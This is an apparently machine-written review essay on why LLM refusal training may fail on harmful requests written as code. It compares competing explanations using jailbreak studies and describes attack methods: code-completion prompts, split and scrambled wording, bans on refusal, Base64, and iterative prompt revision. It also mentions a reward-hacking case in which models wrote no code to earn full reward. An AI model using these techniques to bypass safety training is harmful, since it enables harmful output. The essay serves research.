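# Does Refusal Training Fail to Carry Over to Code? The Mismatched Generalization Hypothesis and Its Evidence

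## The hypothesis and the explanations that compete with it

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests. Many researchers report that it works less well on requests written as code than on those in ordinary prose. According to the coverage hypothesis, this is because developers put too little code into refusal training, so the models learned to refuse harmful requests written in prose. Other explanations fit much of the same evidence, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of how developers build the models.

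### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of development, the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text, including web pages, books and program code, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because both patterns occur in its training data.

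Instruction tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to treat its input as a task to carry out.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the simpler version, the model imitates demonstrations in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal. The other version uses reward, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that this reward model scores highly.

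Neither version deletes anything the model learned in pretraining. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) describes safety training as a shift in probabilities, in which the model can still write harmful text but becomes less likely to do so. The paper takes this idea from research on reasoning, so for refusal it is more a plausible account than a measured fact. But it does explain why one would expect gaps, since training may suppress the ability in only some of the situations where the model could use it.

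### Two ways for refusal to fail

The standard account of such gaps comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Jailbreaks are prompts that get a safety-trained model to do what its training should prevent, and *Jailbroken* proposes two failure modes to explain why they work.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Refusing may then require the model to break an instruction that looks harmless, or to write something that almost never follows such a passage in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself, with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, as their example. In rough form, its reward-based training maximised

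reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (success at predicting pretraining text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer sets. Only the reward term can favour refusal. The other two hold the model close to its earlier behaviour, so some trade-off between safety and text prediction is present even while safety training is under way.

Mismatched generalization is the other failure mode, and the one that matters most for code. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of a set of harmful requests encoded in Base64, against 3% of the same requests in plain English. They add that, for the same reason, safety training may not carry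 over to unusual output formats such as JSON, a data format. This is the closest the paper comes to discussing code, and its results for JSON are mixed. One JSON-based method drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 53% of requests and from Claude v1.3 on none.

The line between the two modes is not always clear. Wei and colleagues count replacing sensitive words with synonyms as mismatched generalization, though most people would call it a disguise. They also label one of their JSON tests "style injection", a technique they elsewhere class under competing objectives. They used the two ideas mainly to design prompts, and the ideas can work well for that without sorting every case cleanly. They concede that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because nobody outside the companies can examine how GPT-4 and Claude were trained. Every later study of a closed model has the same limit.

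### The coverage hypothesis in three claims

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, applied mismatched generalization to code systematically. They reasoned that a ciphered request still encodes a prose sentence, so it may lie closer to the safety data than it appears to a human reader. Code is different enough from prose to be a harder test, and models see plenty of it in pretraining. Ren and colleagues rewrote harmful prose requests as code-completion tasks, and their most effective version succeeded 78% of the time on average across eight models. More recently, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *CodeMimicry*, restated the idea as a "safety generalization lag", in which models keep getting better at code while their safety training remains mostly in natural language. They also report very high success rates, on newer commercial models.

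Stated fully, the coverage hypothesis makes three claims:

1. Refusal-training data consist mostly of prose.
2. Pretraining data contain a great deal of code.
3. Refusal learned on prose does not carry over to requests in code, although the ability to understand and carry out those requests does.

Anyone with access to the datasets could settle the claims about data by counting. The hypothesis depends mostly on the claim about transfer, which does not follow from the other two. A gap in the training examples need not produce a gap in behaviour, since people hope training will generalize beyond its examples. Wei and colleagues note that developers report safety training carrying over from one human language to another. So the hypothesis holds only if code differs from English prose more than other human languages do, in whatever way affects the model's generalization.

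The hypothesis also requires that the model be able to understand the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, gave unclear responses to 91% of the Base64 requests in the test by Wei and colleagues. When a model cannot read a request, its response is not evidence of whether its refusal training generalizes. The hypothesis is worrying for developers because, if it is right, a model that gets better at code also becomes vulnerable to requests that its weaker predecessor could not understand.

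Finally, the hypothesis includes a causal claim, that refusal fails because code examples were missing from the safety data. A researcher could show that safety data contain almost no code and that models refuse less often in code without showing that the first causes the second.

### What the user asks for, and how the request is written

Much of the literature does not distinguish requests in code form from requests for malicious code. A request is in code form if it is written as code or as a technical specification, whatever it is for. A malicious-code request is for a harmful program, and it can be written in plain English. Ren and colleagues, for example, put requests for harmful prose instructions into code form, while many tests of coding assistants use requests for malware in everyday language.

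Ren and colleagues' coverage hypothesis is mainly about the form of a request, so the substantial evidence on requests for malicious code bears on it only indirectly. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, separate requests for information about a harmful topic from requests for a program that does the harmful thing, both of which can be written in prose. They report that each of thirteen models specialised for coding refused the information requests more often than the matching program requests, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. These figures come from their own unpublished benchmark, which is a reason for some caution. If they hold up, a good deal of the weak refusal around code occurs when the prompt contains no code.

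Some recent models do refuse harmful requests in coding settings, so the weakness is not universal either. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested recent models inside coding tools with requests for exploits and for proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Five of the seven closed models refused every request. Another, GPT-5.6 Terra, refused only 35 of the 273 higher-risk proof-of-concept requests. It is still unclear whether putting a request into code form lowers refusal when nothing else about the request changes.

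The same distinction matters when counting training data. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) found 744 malicious-code requests in PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset. The count is based on what people asked for, so it doesn't show how many of the requests were themselves code.

### Concealment

The simplest competing explanation is concealment, which doesn't depend on anything special about code. A model refuses when a request looks harmful, and code prompts tend to look harmless because the names in them are neutral, the purpose is spread over many lines, and comments describe each step in ordinary engineering terms. If this is right, a prose paraphrase that hid the purpose equally well would get past refusal just as often. This explanation also has the advantage of making no claim about private training data.

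The attack studies offer some support for the concealment explanation. The prompts of Liang and colleagues state the harmful purpose largely in comments and descriptions, which are prose inside a code file, and filtering out the comments cut the success rate substantially. That result is a little ambiguous, since removing the comments may also remove the request. The plainest version that Ren and colleagues tried is harder for concealment to explain, because it left the full wording of the request readable and still succeeded about half the time on average. If the attacks worked only by hiding the wording, that version should have succeeded much less often.

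### Competing objectives

A model tends to complete a half-written function. Programmers rarely stop in the middle of a file to refuse to continue, so a refusal there is an unlikely continuation of the kind of code a model sees in pretraining. Instruction tuning strengthens this tendency when a prompt insists on finished code and nothing else. The model may then detect that a request is harmful and complete it anyway. Even if its refusal training included plenty of code, the tendency would remain, though perhaps weaker.

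Ren and colleagues lean towards this explanation, though their paper is best known as evidence for poor generalization. They suggest that code training biases models towards completing code over avoiding harm. To test this, they placed a harmless sorting routine in front of their prompts, and the success rate rose on both models they tried. But the coverage hypothesis also predicts this rise, because the extra code makes the prompts less like the prose used in safety training.

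Liang and colleagues made a more telling comparison by removing the explicit ban on refusals from the instruction that accompanied their code. Success on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 32% with the code still in place, so much of the effect came from pressure in the instruction. But that kind of pressure does not account for all of it, since 32% of attempts still succeeded without the ban.

### Measurement artefacts

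The remaining rival doubts the size of the thing to be explained. Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which a model gives a harmful answer, as scored by a human or model judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what such a number contains. Take n harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ. An attack τ turns each into an altered prompt τ(Pᵢ), the model L responds, and the judge J returns 1 for a harmful answer to the original request and 0 otherwise. Then, with one attempt at each request,

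ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Readers want to know how often the attack would succeed by the correct standard, but the judge only approximates that standard. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity. The first condition is easy to violate. For example, Ren and colleagues gave each prompt one attempt, whereas Liang and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of revision, so their headline figures do not show which code prompts are stronger.

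The second condition is harder to meet for code than for prose. A response to a code prompt may be an empty template, a harmless stand-in or a long analysis of the prompt itself. The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, does not distinguish these responses from harmful ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested code-form prompts on a Llama model that assessed each request before answering, as a defence. It counted explicit refusals in 31.8% of the responses and successful attacks in 4.7%, which leaves nearly two thirds in neither group. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would have put the attack success rate at 68%. The same calculation can also underestimate attack success. In 31% of the successful attacks on a Qwen model in the same paper, the response began with a refusal and then completed the task inside the code.

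Unusual inputs can also make a model's answers worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that prompts in ciphers and rare languages produced much less harmful content than their low refusal rates suggested, probably because the encoding lowered the quality of the responses. This effect may be smaller for code, since current models handle code far better than ciphers.

Judges also disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six scoring methods on the same judge model and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human labels. The hardest cases were among responses that were not refusals. Young and Moody examined thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, and none reported a standard statistic of agreement between raters on its refusal labels.

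The strong form of the artefact explanation is that code prompts lower refusal but do not elicit much harmful content. This is unlikely to explain everything, because Ren and colleagues extracted the answer from the surrounding code before scoring it, and they report 95% agreement between their model judge and human raters.

### Where coverage and concealment overlap

Concealment and missing training can both explain the same failure. A model may complete a harmful function because it did not detect the harm, and it may have failed to detect the harm because it was never trained on harmful functions labeled as harmful. In that case, the missing training causes the failure through concealment.

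The coverage hypothesis can be split into two versions. In one, missing training leaves the model poor at detecting harm in code. In the other, the model detects the harm well enough, but refusal training linked harm to refusal only for prose. Work on model internals can in principle distinguish these versions, because Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, and some jailbreaks that weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal persisted. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in the late layers of a Llama model, and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) studies the step from the harm signal to the refusal signal in role-play prompts.

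If the harm signal stays strong while refusal disappears, concealment is a poor explanation for that prompt. If the harm signal fades, concealment and the first version of coverage both remain possible, and another test is needed to distinguish them.

One such test varies wording and form separately. Each request appears in prose and in code, once with its purpose stated openly and once with the purpose toned down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, built this design from 104 malicious-code tasks, using engineering specifications for the code-form versions. The concealment explanation gains support if refusal follows the wording, but it cannot be sufficient if refusal drops in code form even when the purpose is stated openly. Chen and colleagues warn that their specifications also change the role assigned to the model, the length of the prompt, the detail about implementation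 and the demands on output. A drop in refusal can therefore be attributed only to the combination of changes, and competing objectives could explain it as well as coverage could.

The more direct test of the coverage hypothesis is to add the supposedly missing code examples to refusal training, then check whether the model refuses harmful code requests of kinds not included in those examples. If it refuses only close copies, that would suggest it has learned to recognize just one more disguise for a harmful request.

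### One request in three forms

A harmless case makes the predictions concrete. Imagine a puzzle magazine that trains its assistant to refuse to solve sudokus. The training examples are ordinary messages from readers, and the underlying model knows both sudoku and the programming language Python. A reader can now ask in three ways:

- a sentence: "Please solve this sudoku for me";
- a prose request for a program: "Write a Python program that solves sudokus";
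- an unfinished function: the line `def solve_sudoku(grid):` with nothing underneath.

Every explanation expects the assistant to refuse the sentence, which is just the sort of message it trained on.

The request for a program corresponds to a prose request for malicious code. The concealment explanation predicts a refusal because the word "sudoku" is visible. The competing-objectives explanation mostly predicts one too, because the request is an ordinary instruction with no half-finished text to continue. The coverage hypothesis predicts a refusal if only the form of the input matters. If it also matters that the training examples never called for an answer in code, refusal should be weaker here than for the sentence. The second reading is fair to Ren and colleagues, who describe safety training as prose in both input and output.

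The explanations make different predictions about the unfinished function. The coverage hypothesis predicts that the assistant will complete it, because nothing in its refusal training looked like this. Concealment predicts a refusal, because the function's name reveals the puzzle. If the function is renamed `fill_grid` and the rules are described without naming the puzzle, concealment predicts that the assistant will comply. It predicts the same for a prose message that asks for the digits 1 to 9 in a grid with no repeats in any row, column or block. Competing objectives predicts that the assistant will complete the function under its original name, but will decline more often if the reader relaxes the demand for finished code. If the assistant returns a function whose body contains only a placeholder, a count of refusals will include this as a failure to refuse, even though the assistant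 hasn't solved a sudoku.

The table sets out these predictions for real harmful requests. A dash means that the explanation makes no particular prediction.

| Test | Coverage | Concealment | Competing objectives | Measurement artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated openly, in code form | Refusal fails | Refusal holds | Refusal fails under pressure to complete | Few refusals, little harmful content |
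| Purpose disguised, in prose | Refusal mostly holds | Refusal fails | Refusal mostly holds | – |
| Same code, less pressure to complete it | Little change | Little change | Refusal returns | – |
| Harm signal inside the model when refusal fails | Weak or intact | Weak | Intact | – |
| Code examples added to refusal training | Refusal returns, also on new kinds of code | Refusal returns only for similar disguises | Refusal returns in part | – |
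| Stricter scoring of the answers | Gap between code and prose remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

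## How much code is in pretraining and in safety training

There is good evidence that recent open models are pretrained on a lot of code. The older public refusal-training datasets are probably mostly prose, but almost nobody has counted, and some recent developers train on a wider range of requests than the hypothesis assumes.

### Code in pretraining

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, report that code makes up between about 6% and 35% of their pretraining data. The highest figure comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company Reflection designed Beam for coding and trained it on slightly more code than English web text. The other figures in the table come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not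 as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which compares the data mixtures that several developers reported.

| Model | Code in pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 35.5% | All 23.8 trillion training tokens |
| German–English model | About 15% | 3.38 of 23.05 trillion tokens in the first-phase pool |
| SmolLM3 | 12.0% | First stage |
| A.X K2 | 8.6%, then 18.8% | First and second stages, as planned |
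| Olmo 3 | 6.9% | Code from GitHub, in the main pretraining mix |
| Marin | 6.1% | First phase |

These shares are not strictly comparable because developers define code differently. Code made up 18.83% of A.X K2's second stage when its developers grouped the data by source and purpose, but 7.35% when they grouped it by language. The difference is probably text about programming written in a human language. The Olmo 3 figure may be too low because it covers files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but leaves out any code on ordinary web pages.

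Even a low share amounts to a lot of code. Code's 6.89% share of Olmo 3's pretraining data is 409 billion tokens, which its developers reached by making about three passes over a pool of 137 billion. Reflection also repeated code, averaging 2.3 passes compared with 1.5 for English web text. The safety filters it describes for pretraining data targeted personal information and "not safe for work" material. It leaves filters for individual harms for later, so code that is useful for malware may well have stayed in.

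Figures for older models are less certain. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) estimates that code made up roughly 8% of the pretraining data for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, but notes that Meta did not disclose the exact mix. The estimate seems to come from a table of languages whose "unknown" category was only partly code, so the true share may be lower.

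OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no such breakdown for their main closed models. The claim that these models trained on a lot of code is an inference from how well they write it, though it's hard to see how they could do so otherwise.

### What public safety datasets contain

A safety dataset could include code in at least three senses. It could contain prose requests for malicious code, harmful requests written as code, or refusals the model gives while acting as a programming assistant. A dataset might have many examples of one kind and none of the others.

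*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026) found 744 malicious-code requests in PKU-SafeRLHF with an automatic filter, and this is still the best available count. The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, according to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). If the filter covered all the prompts, about 1.7% of them ask for malicious code.

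The filter, a language model called Qwen3-32B, selected prompts by what they asked for. It would miss a request for a scam letter written as an unfinished function, so the dataset may contain requests in code form outside the 744 as well as among them. The count also does not measure refusals. Ji and colleagues collected and labelled several answers to each prompt, some safe and some harmful, so a malicious-code request in the dataset does not always come with a refusal.

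The way Ji and colleagues built the dataset suggests that requests in code form are rare. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, using guidelines and examples for each of 19 kinds of harm, including cybercrime. The instructions varied the severity of the harm, and a later step added context to make the prompts longer and more diverse. The researchers describe no step that varied whether a request was prose or code.

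Other public datasets also seem to be organised by subject. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes CB-Safety, which pairs about 5,000 harmful instructions with refusals and covers topics such as illegal activities and hate speech. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 examples in which the model produces one fixed sentence about not answering and then declines. The sample printed in the paper is a prose question asking for an actor's home address. One sample proves little. Anyone could download these datasets and count the requests in code form, which would be much better evidence than descriptions of topics.

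At least one public project has put a lot of code into safety training. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for coding assistants that uses 93,000 seed prompts. About 24,000 are requests for help with malicious computer activity, and the other 69,000 are meant to make the model write code with security flaws. Some of the latter are requests to complete or edit code, so they probably contain code themselves.

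That comes closer to filling the supposed gap than anything in PKU-SafeRLHF, but most of it does not teach refusal. For the prompts about security flaws, Liu and colleagues wanted the model to write secure code. An early version of their reward gave full marks to any response without a flaw, and models learned that they could always earn full marks by writing no code. The researchers then reserved the full reward of 1 for responses that contained secure code and gave refusals 0.8. So a model could be trained on thousands of these code-related safety examples and learn mainly to write safer programs. The 24,000 prompts about malicious activity are more relevant to refusal, though they may still be mostly prose requests.

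### What developers disclose about safety training for code

Meta comes close to confirming that the safety data for Code Llama, its coding version of Llama 2, contained little code. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, started from Llama 2 and trained most versions on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. To help the instruction-following versions inherit Llama 2's safety properties, they reused the helpfulness and safety examples that Meta had collected for Llama 2. They say that this dataset had few examples of code-related tasks.

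Coding examples written or judged by people would have been expensive, because the work required professional developers. Rozière and colleagues instead had models write programming questions, tests and solutions, and kept about 14,000 sets in which a solution passed its tests. Each example trains the model to solve the problem. Code Llama received a great deal of new code and thousands of new coding instructions, while its safety examples came from a general-purpose chatbot. The safety improvements that Rozière and colleagues highlight are on benchmarks of truthfulness, toxicity and bias.

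This supports the coverage hypothesis fairly well for one model family in 2023. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because "few examples" describes the whole instruction dataset, not just its safety part.

Reflection's account of Beam is the most detailed recent one. After pretraining, the company trained two versions of the model separately, one on tasks such as software engineering and using a command line, and the other on safety and more general alignment. It then trained the final model to match the behaviour of both, a procedure called distillation. Most of Beam's later coding training and most of its refusal training therefore took place in different copies of the network, which is a reason to worry that refusal would not carry over to code.

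Safety examples made up 1.6% of the demonstrations for the safety version. In its reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The safety tasks included single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and dangerous uses of tools. Reflection does not list code requests as a separate category, but its description implies that some of the jailbreaks were encoded. Dangerous tool calls are also closer to code than ordinary questions are.

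How the company chose the demonstrations matters more for the hypothesis. In each round it trained a model, looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, and added them to the next round's data. If testers found code-form prompts that worked, those would have entered the training data too. A developer that works this way could close a gap for code soon after finding it, so a count from a 2024 dataset may be weak evidence about a model trained in 2026.

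When Reflection combined the two versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms on the company's own conversational test, and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. Reflection does not report the change for coding requests separately, so it's unclear whether refusal fell more for them than for other requests.

Beam and PurpCode also differ from older refusal training in the responses they teach. Both use written reasoning about safety rules, following an approach that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. For Beam, a model that was given the safety policy wrote this reasoning. Reflection then removed the policy from the training prompts, so Beam had to apply the principles without seeing it. If this succeeds, a model might apply a principle to a kind of request it has never seen, and the number of code examples would matter less. DirectRefusal's fixed sentence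 gives a model much less to generalize from. The answers in a dataset can therefore affect how broadly it teaches refusal, even if the dataset is entirely prose.

For closed models, the claim about safety data is an inference, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the composition of their refusal data. A paper that blames a failure of GPT or Claude on a lack of code in safety training usually infers the lack from the failure, which makes the argument circular unless other evidence supports it. The consistent refusals by most closed models in *CyberDualEval*, however, suggest that their developers do train for coding tools. Those results cannot show what the training data were, or how many examples were in code form.

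### Why instruction following might carry over better than refusal

Even if refusal data are almost all prose, this alone does not explain why refusal should fail on code, because the instruction-tuning data of early models were also mostly prose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT on prompts from hired annotators and from users of earlier versions. Most of the tasks were natural-language ones, such as summarizing, answering questions and writing stories, but they reported that instruction following extended to code.

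If a model can learn to follow instructions about code from mostly prose examples, why can't it learn to refuse harmful requests in code the same way?

Part of the answer may be that researchers hold the two abilities to different standards. Ouyang and colleagues probed whether InstructGPT could follow coding instructions at all, while jailbreak researchers search for prompts on which refusal fails, and some revise a prompt until the model complies. An 80% success rate would look like generalization if the task were following coding instructions, but like a failure to generalize if it were refusing harmful requests in code. Testing this explanation would require measuring both abilities on the same model, with ordinary code and no search for bad cases, which neither the InstructGPT probe nor the jailbreak studies do.

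Some evidence suggests that safety training is narrow even within prose. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, gave 13 models 1,442 malicious queries in several formats. Most models did well when they answered the query directly, but worse when they had to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, or judge whether an answer was safe. Mou and colleagues attribute this drop to safety training designed for generating answers rather than judging them. The study does not test refusal in code, however, and the drop may not come from missing safety-training examples, because choosing the safer answer is a somewhat different skill from declining to write a harmful one.

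Another possible reason is that fine-tuning has to change a model less to teach instruction following than to teach refusal. A pretrained model has seen many coding problems followed by solutions, and instruction tuning only has to make it produce the solution when asked. Refusal training has to make it stop where the text in its pretraining data would almost always continue. This is the competing-objectives explanation again, and researchers have only partly tested it. The comparison by Liang and colleagues shows that pressure in the prompt matters, but not that this pressure explains why refusal generalizes less well than instruction following.

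Refusing correctly also takes an extra step. The model has to work out what the task is, as it would to follow the instruction, but it must also recognise that the purpose is harmful, and code may make that harder. Researchers could test this using the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found, but its existence alone doesn't show which step fails on code.

The form of the answer could also matter. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding* argues that safety training is almost exclusively in natural language because it teaches models to decline with sentences. A model that has to answer in code may therefore not have learned a safe response in that form. The paper tests this idea by training models to produce harmless code in such cases. This experiment addresses the output side of the coverage hypothesis, but not whether a model can recognise a harmful request written as code.

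Finally, ordinary instruction tuning may teach models to treat code itself as a sign that they should comply. Code Llama's 14,000 solved problems, for example, contain no refusals. If models do learn this from many such examples, developers could weaken refusal on code by adding more harmless programming tasks, even without changing the safety data. The Code Llama data make this plausible but do not test it. To test it directly, researchers could train several copies of a model on the same refusal examples, vary only the number of harmless coding tasks, and compare refusal on harmful requests in prose and in code.

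## Jailbreak studies that rewrite requests as code

Most of the behavioural evidence for the coverage hypothesis comes from jailbreak studies. These studies leave little doubt that code prompts can get past refusal, but the reason is much harder to determine because prompts designed to succeed usually change several things about a request at once.

### The founding study

Ren and colleagues built their code-completion prompts from the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They sent each prompt once to eight models, and GPT-4 judged the answers. On a sample of 50 requests answered by three of the models, GPT-4's verdicts matched the human raters' majority verdict 95% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

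The study compared three forms of code prompt. The first kept the wording of the request intact, the second split it up, and the third both split and scrambled it. Ren and colleagues treat each form as further from prose than the one before. The average success rate was 51% with intact wording, 68% with split wording, and 78% with split and scrambled wording.

| Model | Intact wording | Split wording | Scrambled wording |
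|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Instant | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Code Llama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |

Of the eight models, only Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4 follow the pattern in the averages. On GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and Code Llama, about 90% of prompts succeeded with the wording intact, and scrambling it lowered the success rate slightly. On both Llama 2 models, the success rate was highest when the wording was split. The paper's headline claim that code prompts get past every model more than 80% of the time depends on picking the best prompt form for each model.

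### Distance from prose, or a better disguise

Ren and colleagues interpret the rising averages as support for the coverage hypothesis, arguing that refusal carries over less well to inputs that look less like the prose in safety training. But they ordered the three forms by intuition and did not measure how much each one differed from prose or from any safety dataset. The changes that made the prompts look less like prose also broke up the harmful wording, so the concealment explanation predicts the same rise. Competing objectives may predict it too, since the model has more programming to do when it must first reassemble the request.

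The results for Llama 2 7B don't fit well with the idea that distance from prose is what matters, because the attack success rate fell from 88% to 54% when the wording was scrambled instead of split. Ren and colleagues attribute the fall to weak code understanding. They observed that the smaller models often misunderstood the task and gave worse answers as a result. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim about distance harder to test, because a rise in success can be attributed to poor generalization of safety training and a fall to poor comprehension. Researchers could separate the two by checking how well each model handles harmless requests in the same three forms.

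An independent repetition found a similar split between models. In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) tested the same three forms on twelve newer models, using requests from JailbreakBench, another standard set. Average success rates were lower, at 36%, 40% and 56%, but rose in the same order. The large final increase came entirely from the five models they accessed through online services, where average success rose from 29% with split wording to 76% with scrambled wording. On the seven smaller models they ran themselves, it fell from 47% to 41%, and on Llama 3.1 8B from 34% to 12%.

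That fits the comprehension account if the models behind online services were generally the more capable ones. But companies can add separate safety filters to the models they host. If scrambled wording works mainly by getting past such a filter, the increase is weak evidence about refusal training.

Ren and colleagues tested concealment more directly in a smaller experiment on 50 of the AdvBench requests. They kept the harmful wording intact and gave the instructions for finding the task either in prose comments or in working code. With working code, the success rate rose from 2% to 12% on the newer GPT-4 (a difference of only five requests), from 2% to 24% on Claude 2 and from 60% to 92% on Claude Instant, but fell from 94% to 90% on GPT-3.5. Hidden wording cannot explain the increases, because the wording was equally visible in both versions. Competing objectives could, because working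 code gives the model more to complete.

The results for Claude Instant are probably the best single piece of evidence that code form matters. Code prompts that left the request fully readable succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with at most 4% for each of the four other jailbreak methods that Ren and colleagues list.

The same experiment also suggests that safety training carries over to code to some extent. When the instructions were in comments, Claude Instant tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 tended to swap the harmful task for a harmless one and complete that.

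Ren and colleagues also asked seven of the models whether their own answers were harmful, showing them each answer first as code and then as plain text extracted from the code. GPT-3.5 flagged 40% of its answers as code and 84% as text. Claude 2 flagged 68% and 84%, and four other models also flagged more answers as text than as code. The exception was Code Llama, which flagged 98% of its answers as code and often declined to judge the text. The researchers attributed the 98% rate to oversensitivity to certain words.

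The content was the same both times, so code format seems to make harm harder for most of these models to recognise. This favours the version of the coverage hypothesis in which missing training leaves a model poor at detecting harm in code. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model that is poor at grading its own answers may still recognise a harmful request.

### Llama 2 and Code Llama

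Comparing Llama 2 70B with Code Llama 70B is close to a natural experiment, because Meta reused Llama 2's safety examples for Code Llama. Code prompts that kept the wording of the requests intact succeeded on 40% of requests to Llama 2 and 93% of requests to Code Llama. Ren and colleagues conclude that improving a model in a domain such as code may increase the safety risk in that domain.

The gap nearly disappears with split wording (90% for Llama 2 against 93% for Code Llama) and is modest with scrambled wording (70% against 82%). With intact wording, Llama 2 often gave a safe response, which Code Llama rarely did. Since Llama 2 carried out 90% of requests when the wording was split and harder to read, its lower rate with intact wording more likely reflects safety training than a failure to understand the code.

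The coverage hypothesis only partly explains this. If neither model's safety data covered code well, refusal should have failed on both. The main known difference between them is the extra code training, which could have strengthened the tendency to complete code. It could also have weakened refusal in general, as other kinds of further training might.

Some evidence counts against a general loss of refusal. A cipher-based jailbreak in the same study succeeded on only 4% of requests to Code Llama, and Young and Moody report that their thirteen coding models refused nearly all harmful requests for information. But Ren and colleagues give no rates for plain prose requests to the two Llama models, which would test this directly. Meta also changed the instruction tuning between the two models, so code training may not explain the whole gap.

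### Rare programming languages

Ren and colleagues also claim that refusal generalizes less well to programming languages that are rare in training data. They tested 50 requests in Python, C++ and Go, keeping the wording of each request intact.

| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Instant | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 16% | 40% |
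| Claude 2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |

Ren and colleagues highlight Claude 2's rise from 24% in Python to 74% in Go. But its rate in C++, which they list with Python as a popular language, was already nearly as high as in Go, so this result counts mostly against their claim. GPT-4's results support the claim, because its large increase came with Go. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant were too close to 100% in Python to show much difference. The researchers also used GPT-4 to translate the prompts from Python automatically, and the translations may differ in structure as well as language.

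The coverage hypothesis may not predict a difference between programming languages. The researchers cite each language's share of the code datasets used for pretraining, but the hypothesis concerns refusal data. If refusal data contain almost no code, they cover Python about as badly as Go. A difference would make sense if developers had added some Python, and little code in other languages, to their refusal data, but the study has no evidence about that.

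Later results give the claim little support. Liang and colleagues reached 98% in Python, Julia and Java and 96% in Go on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for an effect of rarity. The average number of attempts is slightly more informative. It was 1.18 for Python, 1.44 for Julia, and 1.58 for both Go and Java. Julia is much rarer than Python or Java but falls between them, so the order does not follow rarity either.

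*Smoke and Mirrors* (2025) tested malicious-code requests and found PHP the easiest language to exploit. Python and HTML were more resistant on a stricter measure of whether the resulting code was malicious. The test set had a single Java task of one type, and the tasks may have differed between languages in other ways.

### Newer models and the older prompts

Liang and colleagues tested eight more recent models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 chat, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 AdvBench requests. In their method, a second language model writes the code prompt and revises it after each failure. The method succeeded within five attempts on an average of 96.25% of requests, and on at least 90% for every model. The average was about the same on 70 requests from another set, HarmBench, though the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 74%.

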